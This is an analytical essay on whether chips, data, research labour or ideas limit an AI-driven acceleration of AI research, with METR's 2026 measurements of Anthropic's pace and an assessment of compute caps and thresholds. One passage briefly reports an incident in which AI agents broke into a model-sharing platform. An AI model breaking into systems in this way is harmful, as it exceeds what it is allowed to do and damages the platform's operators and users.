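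Progress would probably accelerate slowly compared with a software intelligence explosion. More copies of an AI system can collect more experience at once, but they can't make a five-year investment pay off in one year. On the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel also expects diminishing returns, with the first thousand AI consultants each learning a lot and the next thousand learning less.

Cunningham and colleagues describe the same process as a feedback loop, in which better AI raises economic output, more output generates more data, and more data improves AI. Progress would keep accelerating without better algorithms or more chips only if the loop's strength exceeded 1, and nobody has measured that strength. They cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. The first step of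 the loop, from better AI to higher output, was therefore probably weak.

Self-driving cars show how slow this kind of learning can be. AlphaZero learned chess in four hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars have taken decades, partly because safety limits how fast engineers can try things on real roads. If most work is like driving, takeoff could last five to 20 years or longer. Reed thinks even learning to do AI research would take extra years. He told Transformer that if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would need months of recordings to begin, and their first attempts to use the recordings would fail.

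### Davidson's case that data would only slow a takeoff

Davidson replied to arguments of this kind in September 2026 and defended the same conclusion in a Forethought podcast that November. His claim is about what happens once AI can do AI research, and he accepts that data might considerably delay that point. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try.

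Faster software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data, so it doesn't require ever larger datasets. Researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. AIs doing research would also work inside the company that trains them, where they could see their own mistakes and design practice tasks to correct them.

Next, these AI researchers would look for a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. People show that learning this efficiently is possible. The AI researchers might find a better way to train models from scratch, to let a model learn from a long working session, or to have it practise in simulations based on a little real experience.

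Such an algorithm would then have to work outside the data centre. Davidson distinguishes a trained model from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both games. The Transformer was designed for text but also works well on images, sound and robot control. The human brain evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory. Developers could also test for this by developing a learning method on coding and mathematics, trying it on accounting software, video games and government computer systems, and keeping only methods that worked on all of them.

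This is a good answer to Reed's doubt that anyone could judge a learning algorithm without the full range of real problems, because the test only needs varied tasks. The evidence from the brain is less convincing. The brain evolved among messy problems with late and unclear feedback and later proved able to handle tidy ones such as mathematics, whereas an AI learning algorithm would have to transfer from tidy problems to messy ones. The Transformer's spread to robotics supports Davidson's argument more directly, but robots still learn far more slowly than people. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not made robots good at open-ended tasks.

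With an efficient learning algorithm, AI would need only about as much experience of a job as a person gets. Davidson calculates that if 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience for each occupation. This would probably be enough for work in which results come quickly. But the recordings would miss any outcome that took more than four months to appear, and they wouldn't show what would have happened if people had acted differently.

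Companies might also refuse to share their data, since it may give them an advantage over competitors. Forethought gives the example of a sandwich industry in which a bread, a butter and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry's profits would rise from $3 to $9. If only two sold, profits would rise to $5, but the third company would have the one scarce ingredient and take $4, so each company has a reason to refuse. Davidson expects most companies to agree anyway, often to exclusive deals in which the AI trained on their data works only for them. A company whose competitors had adopted AI couldn't refuse for long. He guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

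### The ceiling on human data and the paradigm tax

Davidson does expect two shortages to slow the explosion itself. The first comes from what he calls the human-quality ceiling. AI companies have improved their data by filtering out bad text and copying from experts and well-made software. Once AI is better than any expert, it has no better examples to copy and must create them. It can do this to some extent, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one and a model that thinks for a long time can produce work for its successor to imitate, but this takes scarce compute.

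The paradigm tax is the extra difficulty AI would have in using new techniques that no one has written about. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of articles, discussions and programs, but an AI that invented a replacement would have no such material about it. Because the first AIs to do research would still learn inefficiently, a few papers describing the new technique wouldn't be enough. They would have to generate a large and varied set of examples, or do without the technique. AI might therefore be as good as people at using existing methods but worse at using new ones it invents.

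Davidson argues that a data shortage would not stop acceleration, because it would make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose that without a shortage it would take four months to get from human-level AI to somewhat better AI, and another month to reach superintelligence. If both steps take 50% longer, they last six months and a month and a half, so the second is still a quarter as long as the first. He would be surprised if data shortages more than doubled the total time.

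With those figures, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to prevent acceleration. But the figures are only illustrative, and the estimates of r imply that a much smaller increase would be enough. If r is 1.2 and doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, each doubling of software efficiency takes 89% as long as the last. A handicap that grew by 12% with each doubling of efficiency would then prevent acceleration. If doubling the number of researchers makes research only 23% faster, as Davidson and Houlden assumed, the handicap would need to grow by only 3.5% per doubling of efficiency.

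Even a constant handicap slows progress when it first applies. If it makes each doubling take 50% longer once AI passes the human-quality ceiling, then at an r of 1.2, progress needs about four doublings to regain its earlier pace under the first assumption and about twelve under the second. Davidson and Houlden expect r to fall from 1.2 to 1 once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limit, which is three to nine doublings across their range of estimates. Under the second assumption, progress would therefore stop accelerating before it regained its earlier pace.

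The loss of human data might also reduce r. Estimates of r come from past efficiency gains, much of which came from better data. If a sixth of the gains depended on human expertise that AI couldn't replace, an r of 1.2 would fall to 1, and progress would stop accelerating. Davidson lowers r in this way for algorithms that work only at large scale, but he treats the loss of human data as a fixed setback. That is right only if AI can keep improving its own data as steadily as people improved theirs.

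It is hard to say how far r should fall. In many fields the data is already close to the best that people can produce, and if progress there hasn't slowed, the fall is probably small. It is even possible that r would rise. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches this human ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress and would disappear once data passed the ceiling. Davidson thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely, because copying good data is a different kind of work from creating it. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that isolate the contribution of data to software gains, which would help settle how r should change.

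The paradigm tax is even less likely to stay constant. An AI's second invention would build on its first, which it had learned only from its own writing, so gaps in its understanding could accumulate and raise the tax. But if the AI invented more efficient ways to learn, the tax would shrink, and it would disappear once the AI could learn a new technique from a short description. Whether the tax rises or falls depends on how early AI finds such a learning method.

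One reader of the essay suspected that progress couldn't accelerate at all before then. Judging which ideas are promising in a changing field is a skill that researchers learn from few examples. Davidson expects people to keep making these judgements at first, and thinks that AI on its own could partly make up for poor judgement by testing constantly. That would use a lot of compute for experiments, so a shortage of data could make the shortage of chips worse.

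Davidson is probably right that a shortage of data wouldn't stop progress. His stronger claim, that progress would still accelerate, holds only if r is well above 1 after the loss of human data, and we can't establish that from current estimates.

### Fast progress only where answers are easy to check

Reed and Davidson could both be right, but about different kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which help with work in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so progress in them could accelerate while broad capabilities improve slowly.

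Algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself when:

s + n > 1

Here s is the effect of past discoveries on the pace of new ones, and n is the strength of the loop through narrow capabilities. Both are elasticities. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, a stricter condition usually has to hold:

s + n + c > 1

The new term, c, measures how the benefit of better algorithms to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If s is 0.3 and n is 0.9, their sum is 1.2 and algorithms improve faster and faster. But if each 1% gain in efficiency makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to further gains, then c is −0.3, the total is 0.9, and the growth of broad capabilities slows. A shortage of data on real work could have this effect, because better algorithms would have less and less new material to learn from.

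Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate on a narrow set of tasks in the near term than on a broad one. That set would include tasks that a computer can check without outside help, such as software development, mathematics, games and parts of chemistry. This fits Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, which describes AI mastering the fields that researchers concentrate on and improving unpredictably elsewhere. The set would also grow, because better coding AI can build realistic simulations of more kinds of office work for AI to train on.

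If AI speeds up only some kinds of AI research, progress might accelerate in short spurts. AI may be good at speeding up the code that runs on chips, which can be tested in minutes, and worse at designing new kinds of models. If two parts of training each use half of the compute, reducing one part's compute to zero only doubles efficiency. After that, progress depends on the part that AI can't improve.

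In this outcome, takeoff speed varies by field. AI could far surpass people in mathematics and programming within months but take years to learn to manage a company or run a hospital ward. That would be less disruptive than a general takeoff, but not necessarily safe, because breaking into computer systems also provides quick and clear feedback.

A narrow takeoff could also turn into a broad one. Cunningham and colleagues note that an AI system working to improve its benchmark scores might discover how to learn efficiently from experience after deployment. Davidson's argument would then apply, and the slower fields could catch up within a year or so. People in those fields would see a sudden change after a long period in which AI seemed unable to do their jobs.

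## How to tell which limit binds, and what the evidence of 2026 shows

Research managers at AI companies probably know roughly what they are short of, so the simplest test is to ask them what effect doubling their researchers or compute would have, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Adding a question about doubling the data budget would cover the third input. The input they expect to help most when doubled is probably the current limit.

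Survey answers would be a poor guide to what happens once AI multiplies research labour. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises the pace of progress by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 37% if ρ is −0.5, a difference no manager could detect. But after a thousandfold increase in labour, the pace would be about eight times as high in the first case as in the second. A survey could therefore identify the current limit without settling whether chips would tightly limit a software intelligence explosion.

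### Budgets and experiments

Budgets give much the same information as a survey, because an input's share of a cost-minimizing company's spending equals its elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even when a company chooses badly, the shares show what its managers believe. Judging by public figures, experiment compute is probably the largest item. Final training runs use only a small part of OpenAI's research compute, and the proportions are similar for OLMo 3, a family of language models.

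This rule fails when a company can't buy all it wants at the going price. If chips have a waiting list, or nobody sells data of the right quality, the company spends less than it wants to, and its budget understates the shortage.

An experiment that changes one input and holds the rest fixed would give better evidence. Giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips is expensive, but AI labour is cheaper to vary. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model (gives it further training for a particular purpose). METR randomly gave each person either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. Better AI labour evidently speeds up this kind of engineering, which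 has quick and clear feedback. The pilot didn't test how much extra chips would have helped.

Another METR test, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, varied the money spent on AI agents trying to improve the NanoGPT speedrun. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but found hardly any others after spending a few thousand dollars. That money paid for experiments as well as for running the agents, so a shortage of chips doesn't explain why they stalled, and they seem to have run out of ideas. The agents' results come from a single run, though, on a problem that people had been working on since 2024.

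Outsiders can't run most of these tests. AI companies don't publish how much they spend on running AI systems as researchers, and public headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of spending on data. They also found no price index that suits AI research, where compute gets cheaper every year but wages don't.

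Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents and how compute is divided between uses. It includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Regular figures on compute would help outsiders follow what companies value, but only an experiment or a survey can show what companies would achieve with more compute.

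### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to test whether AI can already accelerate its own progress without more chips or staff. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Without it, progress can keep accelerating only if other inputs grow.

Their condition multiplies three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

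The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It corresponds to r before any adjustment for more capable models. Cunningham and colleagues use the usual estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year. They assume research effort also grows 3× a year, because staff numbers at leading companies have grown 2–3× a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3×. The return is then ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1.

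They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method of the *Rosetta Stone* paper to put many benchmarks on one scale. Across models, each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points, or 6.5 points per unit of the natural logarithm of compute. If a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal increase in compute, it also adds 6.5 points per log unit.

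The remaining number is how much one more ECI point increases research effort. For the product to exceed 1, the increase has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. One more point requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, and with a return of 1, gaining the next point just as quickly takes about 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates only if the last point increased research effort by more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research more than about 15% more productive.

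The actual figure seems to have been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey that Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If 3.7 Sonnet gave no speedup, productivity rose by about 9% per point, compounded.

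Cunningham and colleagues think the 4× is very likely too high. It also counts only labour, though research needs compute too. If labour has a weight of 0.55, as in Tadepalli's formula, the 9% falls to just under 5%. But the gain probably built up unevenly. If all of it came with the last nine points, the figure for those points would be about 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

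The threshold also depends heavily on the disputed rate of efficiency gains. The table keeps the growth of research effort at 3× a year.

| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.43 | 36% |
| 3× | 1.0 | 15% |
| 6× | 1.6 | 9% |
| 10× | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows 10× a year, which is Anson Ho's current guess, the threshold is 7%, below the estimated 9%. The two are equal when efficiency grows about 7× a year. But the threshold falls only if research effort kept growing 3× a year while efficiency grew faster, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute that goes to AI coding work suggests that effort has been growing faster too. If both grew 10× a year, the threshold would be 15% again.

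The low rate of 1.6× from the small-scale studies may be the most relevant, because the condition is about progress with a fixed stock of chips. At that rate, the loop would be far too weak to sustain itself, though including post-training would probably raise the rate somewhat.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

Seven weeks later, METR published an assessment that found Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

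Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4× when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

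METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This would be the most useful finding for identifying the scarce input, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

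The pace of progress can double even if the loop can't sustain itself. At 9% a point, the strength of the whole loop is 0.09 × 6.5, or a little under 0.6; the unrounded inputs give 0.56. Using 0.56, each 1% of progress that comes from more chips and staff leads to another 0.56% through AI's help with research, which leads to a further 0.31%, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3%. AI could therefore eventually more than double the pace, as long as chips and staff kept growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

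Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to double its progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Capability grows through training compute and better algorithms. If the growth of training compute hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about AI's share.
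2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the new pace, the necessary increase in labour is perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12×, which is close. Other estimates are lower. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the median person said that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that coding agents at least doubled researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, though some of his colleagues disagree.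 Both of these lower estimates predate METR's assessment, and the survey wasn't limited to AI companies.

If Cotra is right, a tenfold gain in labour only doubled the pace of progress, because experiment compute and training compute didn't grow faster and ideas got harder to find. Tadepalli objects that research compute did grow faster, in which case the gain in labour may have been much smaller than tenfold.

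Which input is speeding up progress also matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Under the policy, the company meets a threshold for dramatic acceleration if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI rather than extra compute is the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

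### Three readings of the evidence

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, substantially revised its forecasts after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes METR's figures to mean that AI by itself makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive model gave this less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026.

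They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and dismiss every human researcher than have the best human researchers in the world and no AI. They reach similar dates in several ways:

- Extending the recent growth of AI's research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027.
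- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gives late 2027.
- Extending the productivity gains that staff report gives mid-2028.
- Their full model gives February 2027 when they keep only the simulations that match a 1.7× speed-up, and a later date if they also require the speed-up to have been 1.2× in May.

Most of these methods use recent figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Lifland and colleagues also infer that each ECI point has recently added more to research than the one before. That fits what Cunningham and colleagues expect, but a trend over a few months is weak evidence that no other input will become scarce in the next year.

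By contrast, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, so its present strength is only 0.1 to 0.2. By the same arithmetic as before, AI could then speed up progress by at most 11% to 25%. That fits the lowest of METR's estimates, but a 1.7× speed-up needs a loop strength of at least 0.41. Naam was writing in September, before METR's report, and saw no sign of runaway acceleration at the time. Mowshowitz says that the data from public models alone could still be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview. The acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

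In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026) of the newsletter Interconnects accepts that AI will speed up research but doubts that this leads to general superintelligence. He thinks researchers are impressed by how much better AI has become at engineering. Because a computer can easily measure training speed and the cost of an answer, he expects agents to bring chips close to their maximum useful output within a few years, after which good ideas would matter more than good execution.

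Gains of this kind have a ceiling. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, code that already gets 50% of the possible speed out of a chip can become at most twice as fast. If that speedup doubled the compute available for training, it would add about 4.5 ECI points. METR's pilot measured people making a script run faster, which is the kind of work Lambert expects to accelerate.

Lambert also thinks AI could automate much of the research on pre-training within two to three years, at least for today's kinds of models. There is some evidence that AI is getting better at research judgement too. In an Anthropic test that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with half the time for Claude models from 2025. But making such decisions well is easier than inventing a different kind of model.

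### Chips, power and data in 2026

The supply of AI chips is growing fast, but demand may be growing faster. Training compute for notable models has grown 4–5× a year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3× a year. If both trends continued, a company whose chip stock grew at the average rate could run between a fifth and a third fewer near-frontier experiments each year than the year before. The training trend is based on data up to 2024 and may have slowed since.

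Power, money and local opposition could all slow the growth of the chip stock. Local opposition and other obstacles have led to the cancellation of $85 billion worth of American data centre projects in three years, according to *The Economist* as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. For comparison, OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 alone is more than half that amount. Money may be the more serious constraint. AI companies' revenue has grown about 3× a year, but outside investment funds most of their spending and could fall quickly if investors became less optimistic.

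Good training data may be scarce even though companies spend comparatively little on data. Lambert says many companies that sell reinforcement learning environments have passed $100 million or even $1 billion in revenue, although researchers consider much of what they sell poor. The leading AI companies still find it worth buying, as we would expect if good training tasks were scarce and money couldn't quickly produce more of them. Lambert thinks many of the faults are easy to fix, so any shortage may be temporary.

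### Which limit the evidence favours

METR's findings suggest that a shortage of research labour limited AI progress until recently, since AI's help would have made little difference if labour had already been plentiful.

As AI relieves that shortage, chips become more likely to be the limit. In the CES formula with equal weights, 1% more compute and 1% more labour each raise the pace by 0.5% at first. After a tenfold increase in labour, if ρ is −0.2, 1% more compute raises the pace by 0.61% and 1% more labour raises it by 0.39%. If ρ is −0.5, the figures are 0.76% and 0.24%. The two effects stay equal only if ρ is 0. Company budgets also suggest that experiment compute matters most. Hardware is therefore the best guess for what limits AI research now, but confidence in it is only moderate because the evidence that could confirm it is confidential.

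The case that ideas limit AI progress rests mainly on Lambert's argument and on the agents that stalled in the NanoGPT test. It would be stronger if AI companies used up the easy engineering gains and progress slowed even though they had plenty of chips. So far METR has found no sign of this at Anthropic.

A shortage of data would barely show up in these measurements, because they mostly cover tasks with clear answers, for which AI can generate much of its own training data. Data is more likely to be the limit in most other work, where records of how people do the job are still scarce. Overall, the evidence suggests that more than one limit binds. The same company can lack both chips for its research and data for the jobs it wants its models to do, and more chips would only partly make up for the missing data.

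## What limits on computing power achieve in each case

Chips are probably the scarcest input to AI research in 2026, and they are the input that governments can control most easily, so this seems like a good time for compute governance. But the effect of a limit on compute depends on how fast better algorithms and data make up for the missing chips, and that speed differs between the three regimes.

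### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make compute a good point of control. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it takes thousands of specialized chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A government can keep chips from someone, which is much harder with algorithms, data or finished models because anyone with a file can copy it. Compute is easy to measure and report. Only a few companies can do key steps of chip-making, such as printing the finest circuits.

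Governments can use this control in several ways. Export controls keep chips, or the machines that make them, out of particular countries. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Reporting thresholds impose duties on anyone whose training run exceeds a set number of FLOP. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Caps forbid runs above a set size. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide cap.

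Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter version for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban would cover training runs for models well behind today's best, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

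To enforce this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips and track new ones. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks and 10^24 FLOP in about four years. Someone with a hidden cluster of legal size could easily evade the approval rule, but would need years to break the ban.

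The agreement would have to cover the whole world. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Regulators set a threshold in FLOP because they can't measure danger directly. As algorithms improve, the same number of FLOP produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold.

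Suppose it takes 10^26 FLOP today to train a model with some dangerous capability. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, 10^25 FLOP will be enough after 1/log₁₀(g) years. The training cost falls faster than the FLOP requirement because hardware also gets cheaper. The third column of the table assumes that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, an estimate cited in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The last column applies to MIRI's limit of 16 chips.

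| Efficiency gain per year | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until the cost falls tenfold | Time until one chip can do what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 6.8 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 0.9 years | 1.2 years |

Costs have fallen this fast before. According to Pilz and colleagues, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021, a fall of almost fourfold a year.

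The 10^26 FLOP threshold already seems out of date. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He added that a rule based only on this threshold had failed to cover the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a platform for sharing models.

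Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP. By the table's figures, this would offset one to six years of efficiency gains, after which regulators would have to lower the threshold again.

The disclosure also weakens plans that rely on monitoring large clusters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithms. Publication was supposed to be safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use the algorithms. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so the largest ones, such as Claude Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute.

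Aaron Scher's best guess for the catch-up rate is 20× a year, which would cut the requirement tenfold in about nine months. But part of that speed comes from distillation, and under a worldwide cap no one would train larger models to distill from. Catching up would therefore probably slow down once developers had learned what they could from existing models.

### Who gains from better algorithms

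Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. Under the access effect, a given capability becomes cheaper, so more people can train a model that has it. Under the performance effect, a given budget buys more capability, so the developers with the most compute reach new capabilities first and usually stay ahead.

If efficiency grows 3× a year for everyone, a small company with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after 4.2 years. By then the leader has also gained a factor of 100, so it is as far ahead as before. If the leader's present model is dangerous, governments have those 4.2 years to prepare defences before small companies can train one like it.

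This assumes that better algorithms help everyone equally, but Gundlach and colleagues conclude from their scaling experiments that developers with the most compute have gained far more. With the exponents they measured for the switch to Transformers, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute gets about a sixth of the gain, so a 60× gain for the leader would be about 10× for the smaller developer.

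If many future gains are like this, the access effect is weaker than Pilz and colleagues suggest, and the leader's advantage grows. A compute threshold then lasts longer, because the compute that people with small clusters need falls more slowly. The small-scale studies found gains of about 1.6× a year, which suggests that the first row of the table may fit these people better than the second.

Secrecy has a similar effect. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Pilz and colleagues say that new algorithms now spread mainly when employees change jobs, when information leaks, or when someone else has the same idea.

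But people can use a model without training it. They can pay to use it through the developer's servers, download it if the developer has published its parameters, or steal it. Some dangerous models also take little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It took about 10^20 FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and similar tools could help someone design a biological weapon. No practical compute threshold for general-purpose models would be low enough to cover a training run that small.

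Being ahead also gives the leading company less protection than it seems to. In cybersecurity, a company with better models can sell tools that find security flaws before attackers do. In biology, attack may be so much easier than defence that even a much better model helps little. Safety then depends on when the first irresponsible group gains dangerous capabilities, however far ahead the leader is by that time.

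### When hardware is the limit

When research is short of chips, a cap slows both training and the discovery of better algorithms.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculate the combined effect in the extreme case where discovery depends only on experiments. They measure capability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks that AI agents can complete half of the time. (The length is the time a person would need.) From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. Their argument runs as follows:

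1. Time horizon depends on effective compute, A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute.
2. Efficiency improves at a rate proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is experiment compute. A higher λ means that extra experiments help more, and a higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.
3. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
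4. If training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute, time horizon grows in proportion to the growth rate of research compute.

If compute grew half as fast, time horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. Whitfill and colleagues also used OpenAI's spending forecasts, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that case, AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI with an 80% success rate on those tasks would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This delay is longer because more of the progress needed for the higher success rate would come after the slowdown.

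The evidence for the model is limited. Within two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute across about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top of that range. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive.

The same equations show how a freeze on experiment compute would affect a training threshold. Suppose efficiency and research inputs have both been growing 3× a year, and λ and β are both 1. After the freeze, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage, so a tenfold gain takes 8.2 years instead of 2.1.

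Whitfill and colleagues sketch a version in which research labour matters too. The next table uses that version, assuming labour keeps growing 3× a year during the freeze.

| Weight of labour in discovery | Time for a tenfold efficiency gain with experiment compute frozen |
|---|---|
| 0 (only experiments matter) | 8.2 years |
| 0.5 | 3.1 years |
| 0.9 | 2.2 years |
| 1 (only labour matters) | 2.1 years |

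Tadepalli's formula for Anthropic gives labour a weight of 0.55. At that weight, a tenfold gain takes about three years, so the freeze would extend the life of a threshold by less than a year. The extension would be longer if labour can't easily replace experiments, as in the CES formula with a negative ρ, and shorter if AI makes research labour grow faster than 3× a year.

METR's finding that AI had sped up Anthropic's progress also makes it hard to accept the extreme view that labour doesn't matter. A cap on experiments would therefore probably slow discovery considerably without stopping it. The effect of a cap on training compute is more certain, because a developer who can't use more FLOP loses the growth that extra compute would have brought, whatever its researchers discover.

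### When algorithms are the limit

If ideas are scarcer than chips, a cap on compute would have to be very strict to prevent many discoveries. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models. For each innovation, it adds up the compute used in the paper that introduced it. It then examines which innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps.

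Capping training compute at the amount used for GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations studied, and so would capping hardware at eight H100s. MIRI's limit of 16 chips is looser than the eight-H100 cap. Developing the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on hardware with about 1% of the speed of eight H100s.

A quarter of the innovations took hardly any FLOP, because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and researchers could test them without training a whole model. Some of these still needed many chips at once. Testing ZeRO, a method for spreading a training run across a large cluster, used negligible FLOP but needed hardware as fast as about 50 H100s. That work would have shown up in a count of chips but not in a count of FLOP.

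Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and often the larger tests that show whether an idea still works at scale, so the caps look weaker than they would be. But researchers under a cap would choose smaller experiments and abandon bad ideas sooner. The catalogue also covers only pre-training and only models whose developers published their methods.

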